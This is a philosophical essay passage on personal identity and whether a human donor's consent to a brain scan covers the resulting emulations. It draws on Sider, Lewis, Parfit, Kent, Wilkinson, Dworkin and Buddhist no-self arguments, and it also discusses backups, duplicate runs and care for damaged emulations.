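Sider accepts that there are person-stages but thinks each of us is a single stage, not the long series of them. A stage lasts only a moment, so this seems to imply that he was never a boy. He replies that "Ted was once a boy" is true if an earlier stage was a boy and has the right connection, perhaps psychological continuity, to the present one. On this view, Ted himself still has the property of having been a boy.

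Ted can then say, "I will be Fred, and I will be Ed," but not "I will be both Fred and Ed," because no future stage is both of them. Only one person is in the room before the split, and that person has two futures. On Monday, Mara can truly say that she will go home and that she will wake in a computer. On Tuesday, the emulation and the woman at home can each truly say, "I signed the form."

Sider's stage theory implies that the stage that consents to emulation is not the stage that suffers, and a critic might object to this. But the same is true of any patient who consents to an operation and wakes up sore.

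Sider's later paper *Asymmetric Personal Identity* describes Mitty, who lives a dull suburban life by day and fights crime by night. Nighttime Mitty can truly say he lived a boring life earlier, but Daytime Mitty, who has no idea the other exists, would speak falsely if he said he would fight crime that evening. If personal identity can run in one direction only, an emulation might truly say "I was Mara" although Mara could not truly say "I will be the emulation". It is not clear which of these statements must be true for Mara's consent to cover the emulation. The emulation's complaint that it never agreed would be false, but Mara would have been wrong, when she signed, to think of the risk as hers.

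Cerullo thinks that identity can branch. On his view, what matters is whether a person's consciousness continues, and it can continue in two places at once. After a non-destructive scan, both the donor and the emulation would be continuations of the original person. He cites surgical patients who seem to remain themselves after losing a hemisphere. He also thinks that when surgeons cut the main connection between the hemispheres, both halves continue the original consciousness. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends a similar view against the conjecture that the upload would be a "newly spawned" person with a second set of the donor's memories.

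Cerullo's relation connects the donor to each successor without making the successors one person. It cannot be numerical identity, because the proof about A and B still holds. This brings Cerullo close to Parfit's view that a person can survive as two. A waiver would cover both successors if continuous consciousness gives consent its force, but a defender of Cerullo's view has to argue for that, as a follower of Parfit does.

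Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, rejects Lewis's overlapping people but defends branching on moral grounds, because theories without it do badly on criminal punishment. If branching ends a person's existence, a murderer who had himself copied would leave behind two innocent people. Walker uses the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a word and its two appearances on a page. Anyone who thinks both copies of the murderer are guilty has some reason to think both copies of a donor consented.

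### Three cases compared

The table shows when Monday's signature counts as the emulation's own consent to the risk. Its entries are based on the assumption that psychological links can carry a person into software. On the biological view, the signature doesn't count as the emulation's consent in any of the cases.

| View | Destructive scan, one emulation | Donor survives, one emulation | Destructive scan, two emulations |
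|---|---|---|---|
| Non-branching clause | Yes, it is Mara | No, and read literally the survivor is not Mara either | No, both are new people |
| Nozick's closest continuer | Yes, it is Mara | No, the survivor is Mara | No, the two tie |
| Parfit | Yes | Only if authority follows what matters in survival | Only if authority follows what matters in survival |
| Lewis | Yes, one person signed | Yes, it signed together with the survivor | Yes, both signed together |
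| Sider | Yes, it was the woman who signed | Yes, and so was the survivor | Yes, both were the woman who signed |
| Branching identity | Yes | Yes, if continuous consciousness is enough | Yes for both, on the same condition |

A team that accepts the closest-continuer theory already has to check on the donor's body before it can say whether an emulation consented. A second emulation raises the same problem on both views in the top rows. If a distressed emulation in Leeds remembers discussing and signing the consent form and asks whether it agreed to this, the team cannot answer without finding out whether a second emulation is running in Oslo. The second emulation does not change the first one's pain, the words on the form or what the signer meant by them, yet the form would excuse the team only if the second emulation were not running. The team could even secure its excuse by making sure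 that the second emulation never woke.

One reply is that distant events often change a person's moral position. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad, and may inherit his house without knowing it. This shows that a status can depend on events elsewhere. But the emulation wants to know whether somebody wronged it by exposing it to a risk, and the answer should surely depend on what happened between it and the team.

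Parfit's followers have a better reply: they can detach consent from identity. The emulation in Leeds has the same links to Mara whatever happens in Oslo, so if consent follows those links, it has the same force in both cases. Lewis also keeps the force of the signature constant, but he has to let the number of signers vary. Someone who finds neither view acceptable can conclude, with Chalmers's pessimist, that the emulation is a new person even when no one else has a claim to be Mara. The team would then owe it a justification that does not rely on Mara's signature.

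### When the survivor gets the money

Suppose a company offers Mara $20,000 for a non-destructive scan and permission to run one emulation, at the odds she accepted before. She goes home on Monday with the money. On Tuesday, the emulation wakes as one of the unlucky two and spends a month in severe distress. It remembers signing and planning how to spend the fee.

On the closest-continuer theory, Mara sold something that wasn't hers, because she took money for exposing a new person to risk. On the other views that allow branching, the emulation agreed to the bargain, or did something close to agreeing, but the bargain still looks unfair to it.

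People often accept suffering now for a later benefit. This is sensible for a chemotherapy patient, because the person who has the nausea also gets the extra years. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply this reasoning to society as a whole, as though a gain for one person could make up for a loss to another. This ignores what philosophers now call the separateness of persons. After the scan, the survivor and the emulation are separate in this way, so the emulation will never enjoy the fee paid to the survivor.

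The loser of a fair lottery has no complaint because he could have won, but a defender of the scan can't make the same argument on Sider's or Lewis's view. On Sider's view there was no draw, because Mara was certain to have both futures. On Lewis's view there were two people, and one of them was always going to be the emulation. A defender can say at most that neither of them knew which one they were, so neither could have shaped the terms to suit themselves.

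Ignorance of this kind can make a bargain fair, but real donors would rarely have it. Mara expects to be the one who goes home, so she has good reason to ask for a large fee and little reason to ask for a careful scan. On any view that treats her consent as the emulation's consent, she also misunderstands what she is agreeing to if she signs believing that someone else will bear the risk. The team would have to tell her that, on those views, the emulation's future is as much hers as the survivor's future is.

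A reasonable test is whether Mara would accept the same terms if she were certain to wake only in the computer. If she would, the bargain is acceptable for each person, and nobody has to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss. She might want different terms, such as paying into a common fund. If 100 donors each put in half the fee, the fund would hold $1 million, or $100,000 for each of the eight impaired emulations and the two in distress. Much of the money would do more good if the company spent it before Tuesday on people to watch for distress, since no payment afterwards can shorten the month.

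A healthy emulation may also fare badly. In Chalmers's example, the surviving Dave kept his house and friends because he was Dave. If Dave survives equally as the emulation, that reason no longer favors the original, and Chalmers calls the question of equal rights uncomfortable. In Live Science, Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property. Mara could divide her savings before the scan but not her marriage, and the emulation would remember marrying her spouse.

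### Backups

Once an emulation exists, its owner can save copies of it. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", which do not seem as bad as ordinary deaths. An emulation might take a fatal risk and then return from a backup without its memories since the last save.

Lewis considered a biological version of this, taken from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*. A clinic records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treated the recording as the moment of branching. One person dies in the accident, and the other, who shared every stage up to the recording, lives on after a gap. Anyone who would be satisfied with this arrangement mainly wants at least one of the two to survive, not necessarily both.

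In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks how backups would change our ideas of death and responsibility. He imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with a humanlike mind, who dies in a parachuting accident and loses five months when she is restored from a backup. If the backup had been ten years old, or from when she was five, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. He concludes that death and being the same person would become matters of degree.

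Schwitzgebel then asks whether the restored Shriya must keep a promise that the first Shriya made in July, or go to prison for a crime committed that month. She could argue that if someone had installed her in a second body in March, nobody would hold her responsible for what the first Shriya did in July, and that her case differs only in that she was installed later. One reader replied that excusing her would encourage people to commit crimes and then restore themselves from an earlier copy.

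The restored Shriya's argument also applies to consent. If the first Shriya agreed in July to let researchers experiment on anyone restored from her backups, the Shriya who wakes up could fairly say that she never agreed. It therefore matters that a donor signs before the scan. Suppose the team scans Mara in spring without harming her, gets her permission in summer to run the emulation, and switches it on after she dies in autumn. The emulation wakes with no memory of giving permission, and on Lewis's view it did not share the stage that gave permission. On the closest-continuer theory it might still be Mara, who did sign, although the signing had no effect on its mind.

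Backups also make possible the lethal experiments Sandberg considers. Live Science calls it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for them if the team will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, though Sandberg points out that opinions about which suffering is unacceptable have changed before.

The engineers may follow the same procedure whether such a volunteer says, "I will enter the experiment, and you will restore my backup afterwards," or, "My copy will enter the experiment while I wait." In both cases they may pause the emulation, duplicate the file and run one duplicate in the experiment and one outside it. The first description sounds like a self-regarding risk and the second like an imposed one, but neither duplicate has a better claim to be the original, so the volunteer's wording cannot decide whether the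 experiment is permissible. A more useful test, taken from the paid scan, is whether the volunteer would accept if it were certain to be the one in the experiment, with deletion at the end.

### How many lives are there?

Running many copies also raises a question about numbers. The physicist Kent imagines engineers scanning the brains of terminally ill 21-year-olds just before the patients die. The engineers can run one emulated life for each of several patients, or run the life of one patient, Alice, the same number of times. Copying one scan would probably be cheaper than making many. The emulations are isolated from the world, and Alice's all follow identical paths, so every Alice has the same experiences and none knows about the others.

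If each life has value and values add up, ten runs of Alice are worth as much as ten different people. Kent describes two intuitions against this: replication inferiority, that the extra runs are worth less than the lives of different people, and replication futility, that they are worth nothing. He admits that if someone promised him an extra year of emulated life, and then promised to run the same year again elsewhere, his gratitude for the second promise would be "at best muted".

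A possible reason for futility is that identical runs are not separate lives. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, running the same process twice might produce only one set of experiences. Kent points out that it is hard to say what counts as running something twice, because one could divide every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as two computers working in parallel.

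The proof at the start of the section relied on A and B being different people. If they were perfect duplicates in identical surroundings, someone who accepted the strongest version of Kent's suggestion could say that there was only one life, running in two places. On that view, the proof would apply only once their experiences differed, which would probably happen very quickly outside a sealed simulation.

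Kent discusses good lives, and the intuition about futility is much less attractive for bad ones. Variety may be part of what makes a world with a billion different people better than one with a billion Alices. But variety has no such appeal when the lives are agony, and an emulation in distress is no better off because another is suffering in the same way. If identical runs were a single set of experiences, running a distressed emulation 1,000 times would do no more harm than running it once. It seems easier to doubt the theory of consciousness behind this conclusion than to accept the conclusion.

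Small differences between duplicates should not change whether each one counts. Kent argues that if a perfect duplicate adds no value, a duplicate that briefly sees one pixel in a slightly different shade can add hardly any. By the same reasoning, if two slightly different emulations in distress are clearly two sufferers, two identical ones probably are too.

The consent form should state how many emulations will be run, because copies of a flawed scan all have the same flaws. If a company runs ten emulations of Mara, the chance of a scan that causes severe distress is still 2 in 100, but such a scan would put ten emulations in distress for a month each. A donor who agreed to one emulation has not agreed to this risk, even on views on which she can consent for every branch.

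## Damaged emulations and later selves: consent when psychological links are weak

The case that the emulation is Mara is strongest when it wakes with nearly all her memories, plans and traits, but scan errors can destroy many of these. Suppose one of the emulations in severe distress does not recognise its donor's husband, remembers only scraps of her life, and cannot understand why anyone would want to be scanned. Even someone who accepts the psychological view might hesitate to tell it that it agreed to this.

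Everybody loses psychological links to their earlier selves, though usually over decades. Philosophers have long asked whether a person may put her much later self at risk of harm as freely as she may put her self of tomorrow at risk. Their examples come mostly from smoking, medical treatment and dementia.

### Parfit on great imprudence

Parfit (1984), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, argued that a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares about the man he will be in fifty years need not be irrational. This is almost the reverse of the common view that the boy is foolish but not immoral, because he is the one who will suffer. One of a person's reasons for caring about his own future is psychological connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character. If he faces a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, he will have far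 fewer of these links to the man who suffers the later one. Parfit thought that when a reason for caring is weaker, it cannot be irrational to care less.

Parfit still wanted to criticise the boy, so he offered two moral grounds for doing so. First, if we ought to reduce suffering, it is no excuse that all the extra suffering will be one's own. Second, a person may have special duties to his future self, as a parent has to a child or a doctor to a patient. Parfit thought this would be easier to accept if we spoke of a life as a series of selves. On that view, a future self is like a future generation, which has no vote and cannot defend itself.

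His claim covers great imprudence however soon the harm comes, and weak psychological links only make the claim "easier to believe". But he had in mind people who bring great harm on themselves for no good reason. A dying woman who risks a month of distress for decades of further life has a good reason, whereas a healthy donor who consents because her friends have all had scans may not.

Parfit also argued that if great imprudence is seriously wrong, other people may prevent it, since we think we may stop people from doing serious wrong, though not from acting irrationally. He granted the objections that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to tell what is a mistake. A donor can learn little from a destructive scan that goes badly, and the team knows its scanner's error rate better than she does. But the team does not know better than Mara how much a further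 life in software is worth to her.

### Regan, Wilkinson and ordinary long-term choices

The legal philosopher Donald Regan used the idea of later selves to defend paternalism. If the smoker and the man who later has lung cancer are, for moral purposes, different people, then a law that stops the smoker prevents harm to someone else, and Mill's harm principle permits it. In *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983), Regan wrote that he reached "no general conclusions I have much confidence in".

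But nearly every important choice affects a distant future self. A woman of 22 who trains as a surgeon, marries and takes out a long mortgage is making commitments for a woman of 50 who may share few of her tastes. If the older woman were a different person, the younger one would need her consent and have no way of getting it.

A defender of Regan could compare a person choosing for her later self to a guardian. Parents make long-term choices for their children without consent, as long as the choices are good for the children, so the comparison would allow her to take out a sensible mortgage. But an adult may also give away her money and join a convent, and no guardian could choose that for a child. The comparison therefore leaves her much less freedom than we think she has.

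A better defence of ordinary choices is that people can revise them. The surgeon can change careers at 30 or sell the house at 40, and each time she carries on she takes some responsibility for the original decision. Smoking is a harder case because addiction makes it difficult to stop. A destructive scan is harder still, because nobody exists between Monday and Tuesday to reconsider it.

In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends a narrower view for medicine. He rejects the principle that people may never do to themselves what they may not do to others. His own principle applies only where the links between the patient who decides and the patient who suffers are weak. He thinks the moral reason against causing harm is equally strong whenever the harm occurs, but that weaker links give the patient less self-interested reason to avoid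 it, and so give us less reason to defer to her judgment.

James, a man in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a microchip. If he falls ill, it will probably be soon, while he is still very like the person who refused, so Wilkinson's principle gives no reason to overrule him. It gives more reason to overrule Jenny, who plans a dangerous home birth without medical help. The harm could come within weeks, but becoming a parent or losing a baby can change a person's values so deeply that the psychological links to their earlier self suddenly weaken. Waking up as an emulation might change someone at least as much.

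Even then, Wilkinson would not force surgery on Jenny. Nobody may make a man donate part of his liver to save his brother, so nobody may operate on a patient against her will to protect her later self. But a doctor may refuse to perform an operation that would injure a third party, and Wilkinson thinks a doctor might likewise refuse a treatment that would injure a distant later self. A scanning team that turned Mara away would be refusing a procedure, which is milder than forcing one on her.

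Wilkinson admits that his principle, surprisingly, permits choices that may kill a patient more readily than choices that may leave her alive in a damaged state, because death leaves no psychologically distant later self to be harmed. It would let Mara risk a scan that produces nobody, but might justify stopping a scan that is likely to produce a damaged emulation. This is less odd than it sounds, because if the scan fails completely, all the harm falls on the woman who accepted the risk.

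### Advance directives

An advance directive is a document in which a competent adult says how doctors should treat her if she loses the ability to decide. Wilkinson describes John, who in his twenties became infatuated with a novel about a man who makes decisions by rolling dice. John rolled dice himself and registered a refusal of resuscitation because of the result. He soon dropped the habit but forgot the document. At 50, in good health, he collapses at a party.

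If John's husband had rolled a dice and asked the guests not to call an ambulance, they should have ignored him. Wilkinson thinks the young John's authority is closer to the husband's than we usually suppose. He suggests that an old directive nobody has reviewed could stop being binding, and that doctors could instead treat it like a relative's opinion, as evidence they may override for the patient's good.

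Dementia raises the problem more sharply. In the 1980s the American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser drew on Parfit to challenge the authority of advance directives. Dementia may leave so few psychological links between the person who signed the directive and the later patient that it is, in effect, one person's instruction about another. Dresser thought doctors should attend to what the patient can enjoy or suffer now.

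The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied in 1988 that a person can survive a great loss of memory and character, so the signer and the patient are usually the same person. If the loss is so severe that the signer no longer exists, the patient has probably also lost the abilities that make someone a person. In that case there is no second person whose rights the directive could violate, and the signer may still have a say over what happens to her body, as people do over their remains.

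Ronald Dworkin defended advance directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the example of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who spends her days contentedly with a book she cannot follow and paintings that are all much alike. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, while competent, she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He thinks doctors should obey it and let her die. He distinguishes her experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from her critical interests, which concern what would make her life as a whole a good one. She could judge her critical interests when she signed the directive, but she no longer can. Dresser objected that this sacrifices a happy woman to a judgment she no longer understands, and that people who sign such documents may not know how pleasant life with dementia can be.

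### What carries over to an emulation

Dworkin's argument assumes that Margo has one life, which includes both the signing and the painting. We cannot assume the same of a donor and her emulation, because whether the emulation belongs to her life is the point in dispute. Suppose one of the eight impaired emulations has lost most of its donor's memories but is cheerful and enjoys watching simulated birds. The donor had written that she would rather be switched off than wake up badly impaired. Dworkin's argument gives a reason to follow her instruction if the emulation is the donor. If it is a different person, following the instruction means killing a contented stranger because the donor would have found its life undignified.

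Buchanan's reply is weaker. Dementia tends to destroy a patient's links to her past along with her ability to reason, so a competent person with no connection to the signer is rare. But after scan errors, an emulation might lack nearly all of Mara's memories and still wake as an intelligent adult who can argue with the team. Nobody could deny it rights on the ground that it was no longer a person. It would be more like John than Margo, except that John at 50 still has many memories of being 20.

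A patient with dementia also has the same body and brain as the woman who signed. Someone who doubts that psychological links are enough can appeal to the shared brain, as McMahan does in his own case of Alzheimer's disease. Mara's emulation doesn't share her brain, which the technicians have sliced, so if the psychological links are weak, no other relation can support the claim that the emulation is Mara.

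Dresser's challenge, by contrast, applies even more strongly to emulation. The donor's signature leads to the scan that does the damage, whereas the woman who signs a directive does not cause her dementia. The donor also authorises a procedure that may hurt, while most directives refuse something, such as resuscitation. Wilkinson would let doctors override even a directive that refuses treatment if obeying it would clearly harm the later patient, for example by denying her pain relief. By the same reasoning, Mara could not sign away a distressed emulation's right to relief.

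### Why consent covers the harmed emulations least

Parfit thinks that several moral relations weaken along with psychological links. In one of his examples, a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was 20. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment, and compares a criminal's later self to an accomplice, who can be more or less deeply involved in a crime. He says much the same about promises. If desert and commitment weaken with psychological links, consent plausibly does too.

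This has a consequence for emulations that neither Parfit nor Wilkinson draws, which is that the scan errors that harm an emulation are also likely to weaken its links to the donor. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain one way this could happen. Connections between neurons are thought to store memories, and software that reconstructs a wiring map sometimes misses connections, as researchers found when they checked a map of a fruit fly larva's brain. An emulation built from a map with many gaps might wake with memories missing or distorted, like a patient with amnesia.

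Suppose that consent carries over from donor to emulation to a degree between 0 and 1, and that the degree is 0.9 for each of the 90 healthy emulations, 0.5 for each of the eight impaired ones, and 0.2 for each of the two in distress. These values are invented, like the odds in Mara's case. Even the healthy emulations get less than 1 because Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body behind would itself change a person's needs and goals.

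The average over all 100 emulations is about 0.85, close to full consent, but nearly all of it comes from the healthy emulations, which have the least reason to object. The average over the ten that go badly is 0.44. If severe distress is ten times as bad as impairment, and we weight each case by how bad it is, the average falls to about 0.29. A team that relied on the figure of 0.85 would overestimate consent in the cases where it matters most.

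The distressed emulation also has a weaker kind of connection to its donor than the old smoker has to the boy. The smoker is connected to the boy through an unbroken chain of days, but the emulation is connected to its donor by a single step. Parfit's standard requires each step to preserve at least half the psychological links that hold over an ordinary day. An emulation that kept only a fifth of them would not be continuous with its donor, so premise 2 would be false for it on the psychological view. One that kept about half would be a borderline case.

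Not every scan error would weaken the psychological links between a person and her emulation. A fault confined to the pathways that process pain might leave an emulation in agony but with all of Mara's memories and her whole character. Her consent would cover that emulation about as well as it would cover a healthy one. To judge how far consent reaches, a team therefore needs to know which faults its scanner tends to produce, as well as its overall error rate.

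Unlike scan errors, bad surroundings leave the psychological links intact, at least at first. An accurate emulation shut in a silent, empty room suffers much as Mara would. If the two emulations in distress were suffering for this reason, their value would be 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the average over the ten would rise to 0.58. As far as the links are concerned, a donor is much better placed to consent to bad surroundings than to scan errors.

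But Mara accepted only the risk of scan errors, so her consent form would have to mention the surroundings separately. If the isolation lasted for years, it would probably change the emulation's character, so her consent would weaken as the harm went on.

### Partial survival

It is not clear what consent to the degree of 0.2 would mean. Karpus and Strasser (2025) offer a helpful account of partial survival in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*. They imagine a teleporter that sometimes misses a few cells or puts neurons back in the wrong place. A traveller might arrive with a new favourite flavour of ice cream. A pianist might lose her skill, or an astrophysicist might come to believe the earth is flat. Like Parfit, they think nobody can find the exact point at which the traveller has become somebody else. They go further than he did and suggest that a person's continued existence itself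 comes in degrees.

Karpus and Strasser hold that strong psychological links make the later being the same person, while very weak links carry over only "slivers of personhood". In between, the question of whether the person has survived has no yes or no answer. They focus mainly on chatbots built from someone's personal data, which they expect to have much weaker links to the original than a person normally has to herself. Their faulty teleporter example is closer to a flawed brain scan.

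They also allow that a reader who sincerely adopts an author's beliefs may carry a sliver of the author. They accept that some people will find this absurd and reject the whole approach because of it. The example suggests that a sliver is not enough to transfer consent, because if a waiver passed along with every sliver, Parfit could have consented, very slightly, to an operation on a reader who had adopted his beliefs.

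Perhaps, then, consent carries over only when the psychological links are above some minimum strength. Karpus and Strasser similarly leave open whether a person's responsibility for what a replica of her does varies with the strength of the links or begins only when they are strong enough. With a minimum of 0.6, the donors' consent would cover every healthy emulation and none of the ten that go badly. A minimum of 0.4 would also cover the impaired emulations but not the two in distress.

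Any minimum level of psychological connection for consent will look arbitrary near the threshold, where a few memories could decide whether an emulation agreed to its own suffering. Treating consent as a matter of degree avoids this, but a team must still either run the emulation or not. Partial consent makes more sense as a way to decide what the team owes the emulation afterwards. An impaired emulation with strong links to its donor might be entitled to less compensation than one that remembers almost nothing of the donor's life.

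### Testing fidelity

To find out how far the original person's consent carries over to an emulation, a team would have to measure the psychological links between them. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's behaviour matches the original person's, and propose testing it at several levels. Some tests would compare activity in the simulated network with activity in a real brain, for instance how often neurons fire, how regularly they fire, and whether groups of them fire together. If the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons can fall into an artificial rhythm.

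Other tests would compare the emulation's abilities with the donor's. Linssen and Koene list mazes, memory for sequences of letters, planning puzzles, language tasks, and tests of skill in the person's own field. They also suggest asking about specific personal memories, which would be the most useful test for consent. The emulation's results should match the donor's even where the donor does poorly, so if Mara is dyslexic, her emulation should be too.

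Little of this testing can happen before the emulation runs. Software can look for breaks in the traced wiring beforehand, but firing patterns and memories exist only in a working model. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first set of tests directly after the upload, so that the results reflect the move to a computer and not the experiences that follow. By then, a badly damaged emulation might already be in distress, so the team should first check the network during very short runs. The team would also have to test the donor thoroughly before a destructive scan, because it could not collect missing scores afterward.

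Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. There is no agreed set of tests or pass mark. Researchers also cannot yet read the meaning of a memory from a pattern of neural firing, so a gap that no question covers could go unnoticed.

Accuracy also costs money. Longer reconstruction finds more of the missing connections, but each extra hour finds fewer than the last. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at different levels of quality, and they warn that the cheaper ones might be prone to mental disorders, including new ones. A patient who picks a cheaper treatment bears the consequences, but if Mara picked a cheaper scan to leave more money to her children, the consequences would fall on whoever woke up on Tuesday. The errors that harmed that person would also make it less likely that the person was Mara.

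### The duty of care

Sandberg thinks makers owe a duty of care to a damaged emulation. This duty does not depend on who the emulation is. If the emulation is Mara, the team is like a surgeon whose patient has suffered complications. If it is a new person, the team has injured someone who never accepted the risk, so it owes at least as much care and probably compensation. Linssen and Koene would like the law to make clear who is liable for defects that arise during the upload, and for damage that builds up because a company runs an emulation for a long time at too low a quality.

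It is less clear what caring for a damaged emulation would involve. According to Live Science, Sandberg thinks researchers may not be allowed to switch damaged emulations off, and is unsure whether they would be allowed to store them while trying to make a better version. Gizmodo quotes him asking whether we would store such an emulation "indefinitely". A competent emulation that was suffering could ask its operator to end the simulation and delete the backups. Linssen and Koene compare this to euthanasia, though they expect operators and regulators to disagree about when to allow it. If an emulation cannot express a wish, someone else has to decide for it.

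Pausing the emulation is the safest first response to severe distress. It stops the suffering at once and destroys nothing, so the team can still change its mind. But a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to tell apart from death, so the team would need a review date and enough money to keep the file.

Suppose the team tries to repair the damage by going back to the images of Mara's brain, correcting the tracing and starting a new emulation, which wakes up healthy with all her memories up to Monday. This may be what Mara wanted, but it does nothing for the damaged emulation, whose month of distress the new one does not remember. Deleting the damaged emulation would then replace the patient without treating it. Correcting the damaged emulation's wiring a little at a time, while letting it keep its own memories, would be closer to treatment.

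An emulation in agony would probably welcome repair, but a cheerful one that watches birds might not. It could see the return of its donor's memories and ambitions as the end of the only life it knows, and if it understands the choice, it is entitled to refuse. The donor may have left instructions to repair it no matter what. But if her authority depends on the psychological links between them, then the more a repair would change the emulation, the less authority she has over it.

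## No-self views and what they leave of consent

The disputes so far have been about who wakes up after the procedure. On the no-self view, the consent given beforehand is also in doubt, because no one lasts long enough to accept a risk to herself.

### What the no-self view denies

On a no-self view, Mara has thoughts, aches and memories, and the earlier ones help cause the later ones, but no lasting subject underlies them.

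The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a no-self view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that whenever he looked for himself, he found only some particular perception, such as heat, pain or love, and never a self that had it. He concluded that a person is a bundle of constantly changing perceptions. He thought we mistake the bundle for one lasting thing because each perception resembles or causes the next, so the mind moves easily from one to another. In an appendix, he admitted that he could not explain what ties the perceptions of one mind together.

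Buddhist philosophers had reached a similar view many centuries earlier, and they explained how ordinary talk about people can still be true. "The army retreated" may be true, yet a full account of what each soldier did would leave nothing out. Buddhists call such a sentence conventionally true, and keep "ultimately true" for statements about things that exist however we group them. According to Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, "person" is, like "army", a convenient label, in this case for a causal series of bodily and mental elements. It is conventionally true that an old man is the youth who once committed a crime, and we may hold him responsible for it, although none of the elements that made up the youth still exists.

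The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives a modern account in *Being No One* (2003). He argues that, to control the body, the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its posture, feelings and history. We cannot tell from the inside that this is a model, so we seem to be the thing it represents. An amputee who feels a missing hand is feeling a part of the model that the brain has not updated. If Metzinger is right, an accurate scan would copy Mara's self-model, and the emulation's conviction that it was Mara would show only that the copying had worked.

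All this is close to Parfit's reductionism, and Siderits uses that word for a view he thinks Parfit shared with most schools of Abhidharma, an early Buddhist tradition that analyses experience into its elements. The two positions differ in emphasis. Reductionism explains what a person's identity consists in, and Parfit still spoke of people who exist and survive, while the no-self view denies that the states have an owner. In a Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena tells King Milinda that he is neither the same person as the infant Milinda nor a different one. Siderits explains that no statement about persons can be ultimately true if persons do not ultimately exist. A Buddhist could therefore agree with Parfit about every link between Mara and her emulation and refuse to say, at the ultimate level, that it is Mara or that it is somebody else.

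### Śāntideva's argument

If nobody lasts, why does anyone save for old age? The Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva, by tradition an eighth-century monk, raised a question like this in chapter 8 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for people who seek awakening for the benefit of all beings. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate the verses and compare the ways in which commentators have read them. As an argument, they run roughly as follows:

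1. You try to prevent pain that you expect to feel in the future.
2. That pain does not hurt you now, just as another person's pain does not.
3. "But it will be me" is no answer, because no lasting self connects you to whoever will feel it.
4. So your reason for preventing the pain must be that it is painful.
5. Other people's pain is painful too.
6. So you have the same reason to prevent theirs.

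Śāntideva's example in these verses is a future life, but a fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator, rGyal tshab, applies the reasoning to a single lifetime. In his example, a young man saves money in case he is poor when he is old, though the old man's poverty does the young man no harm today.

Śāntideva supports premise 3 by comparing a person to a queue or an army, which is nothing beyond its members. To the objection that each sufferer should look after his own pain, he answers that the hand protects the foot even though the foot's pain does not belong to the hand.

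Priest and colleagues think the step from premise 3 to premise 4 is weak. If a man drinks too much tonight, tomorrow's headache will occur in the same causal stream as the drinking, not in his neighbour's. That link could give him a special reason to be careful, even without a lasting self. They also warn against relying on the bare claim that suffering is bad whoever has it, because that claim already contains the conclusion. The verses may not be an argument. They are in a chapter on meditation, and some scholars read them as an exercise for training compassion. An editor appears to have later added the lines about suffering without an owner.

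### Paul Williams's objection and a reply

The best-known critic of the argument is the Buddhist scholar Paul Williams (not the Williams who told the two stories about torture). In *Altruism and reality* (1998), he points out that to be selfish, a person only needs to be able to tell himself apart from someone else, whom Williams calls Archibald. The everyday distinction between two people allows this, whatever they ultimately are, so, as Williams writes, "I can still put myself first."

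Williams concludes that Śāntideva must deny that persons exist even conventionally. He thinks this would be disastrous, because someone who could not distinguish a person in pain from a person at ease would not know whom to help. The subtitle of Williams's essay, "How Śāntideva Destroyed the Bodhisattva Path", refers to this problem. Williams also thinks that having one body for life gives each of us a reason for special concern about our own future, since the man who smokes now is the one whose lungs will be damaged.

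Siderits agrees that the argument fails if it denies conventional persons, but he thinks it needs only the claim that we have the convention for a purpose. Children have to learn to care about their own futures. When a parent says, "You'll be sorry tomorrow," the child is indifferent to whoever will be sorry. The lesson is worth teaching because each series of elements is well placed to prevent pain later in the same series. If that is why we teach it, a person who is equally well placed to prevent somebody else's pain has just as much reason to do so.

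Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, doubts that this is enough. Most of us believe both that we should relieve suffering and that we may put ourselves first to some extent. Śāntideva uses the no-self view to undermine the second belief, but it may undermine the first as well, because we formed it while thinking about people who suffer. Harris imagines a world containing only isolated flashes of pain, and has no idea whether anyone ought to remove them. If Siderits replies that pains matter when they are causally connected in a life, the same connections give each of us a reason to put our own pains first. In a later chapter, Harris argues that Susan Wolf's objection to Parfit, that nothing about how we should act follows from reductionism, also applies to Śāntideva, although he thinks Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering provide an answer.

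The argument shows that "it will be me" needs some support, though it does not prove that we must care equally about everyone. Someone who says that a patient may accept a risk because he will be the one to bear it has to explain what that means if nothing in him lasts. At least three conclusions about consent seem possible.

### If every future risk falls on someone else

If we take premise 3 as far as it will go, nothing that exists in Mara on Monday will still exist in the emulation on Tuesday, so her risk is imposed and her consent cannot waive it. But the same is true of a man who signs a consent form in the morning and has his appendix removed in the afternoon, so no consent to future harm would ever have been a waiver.

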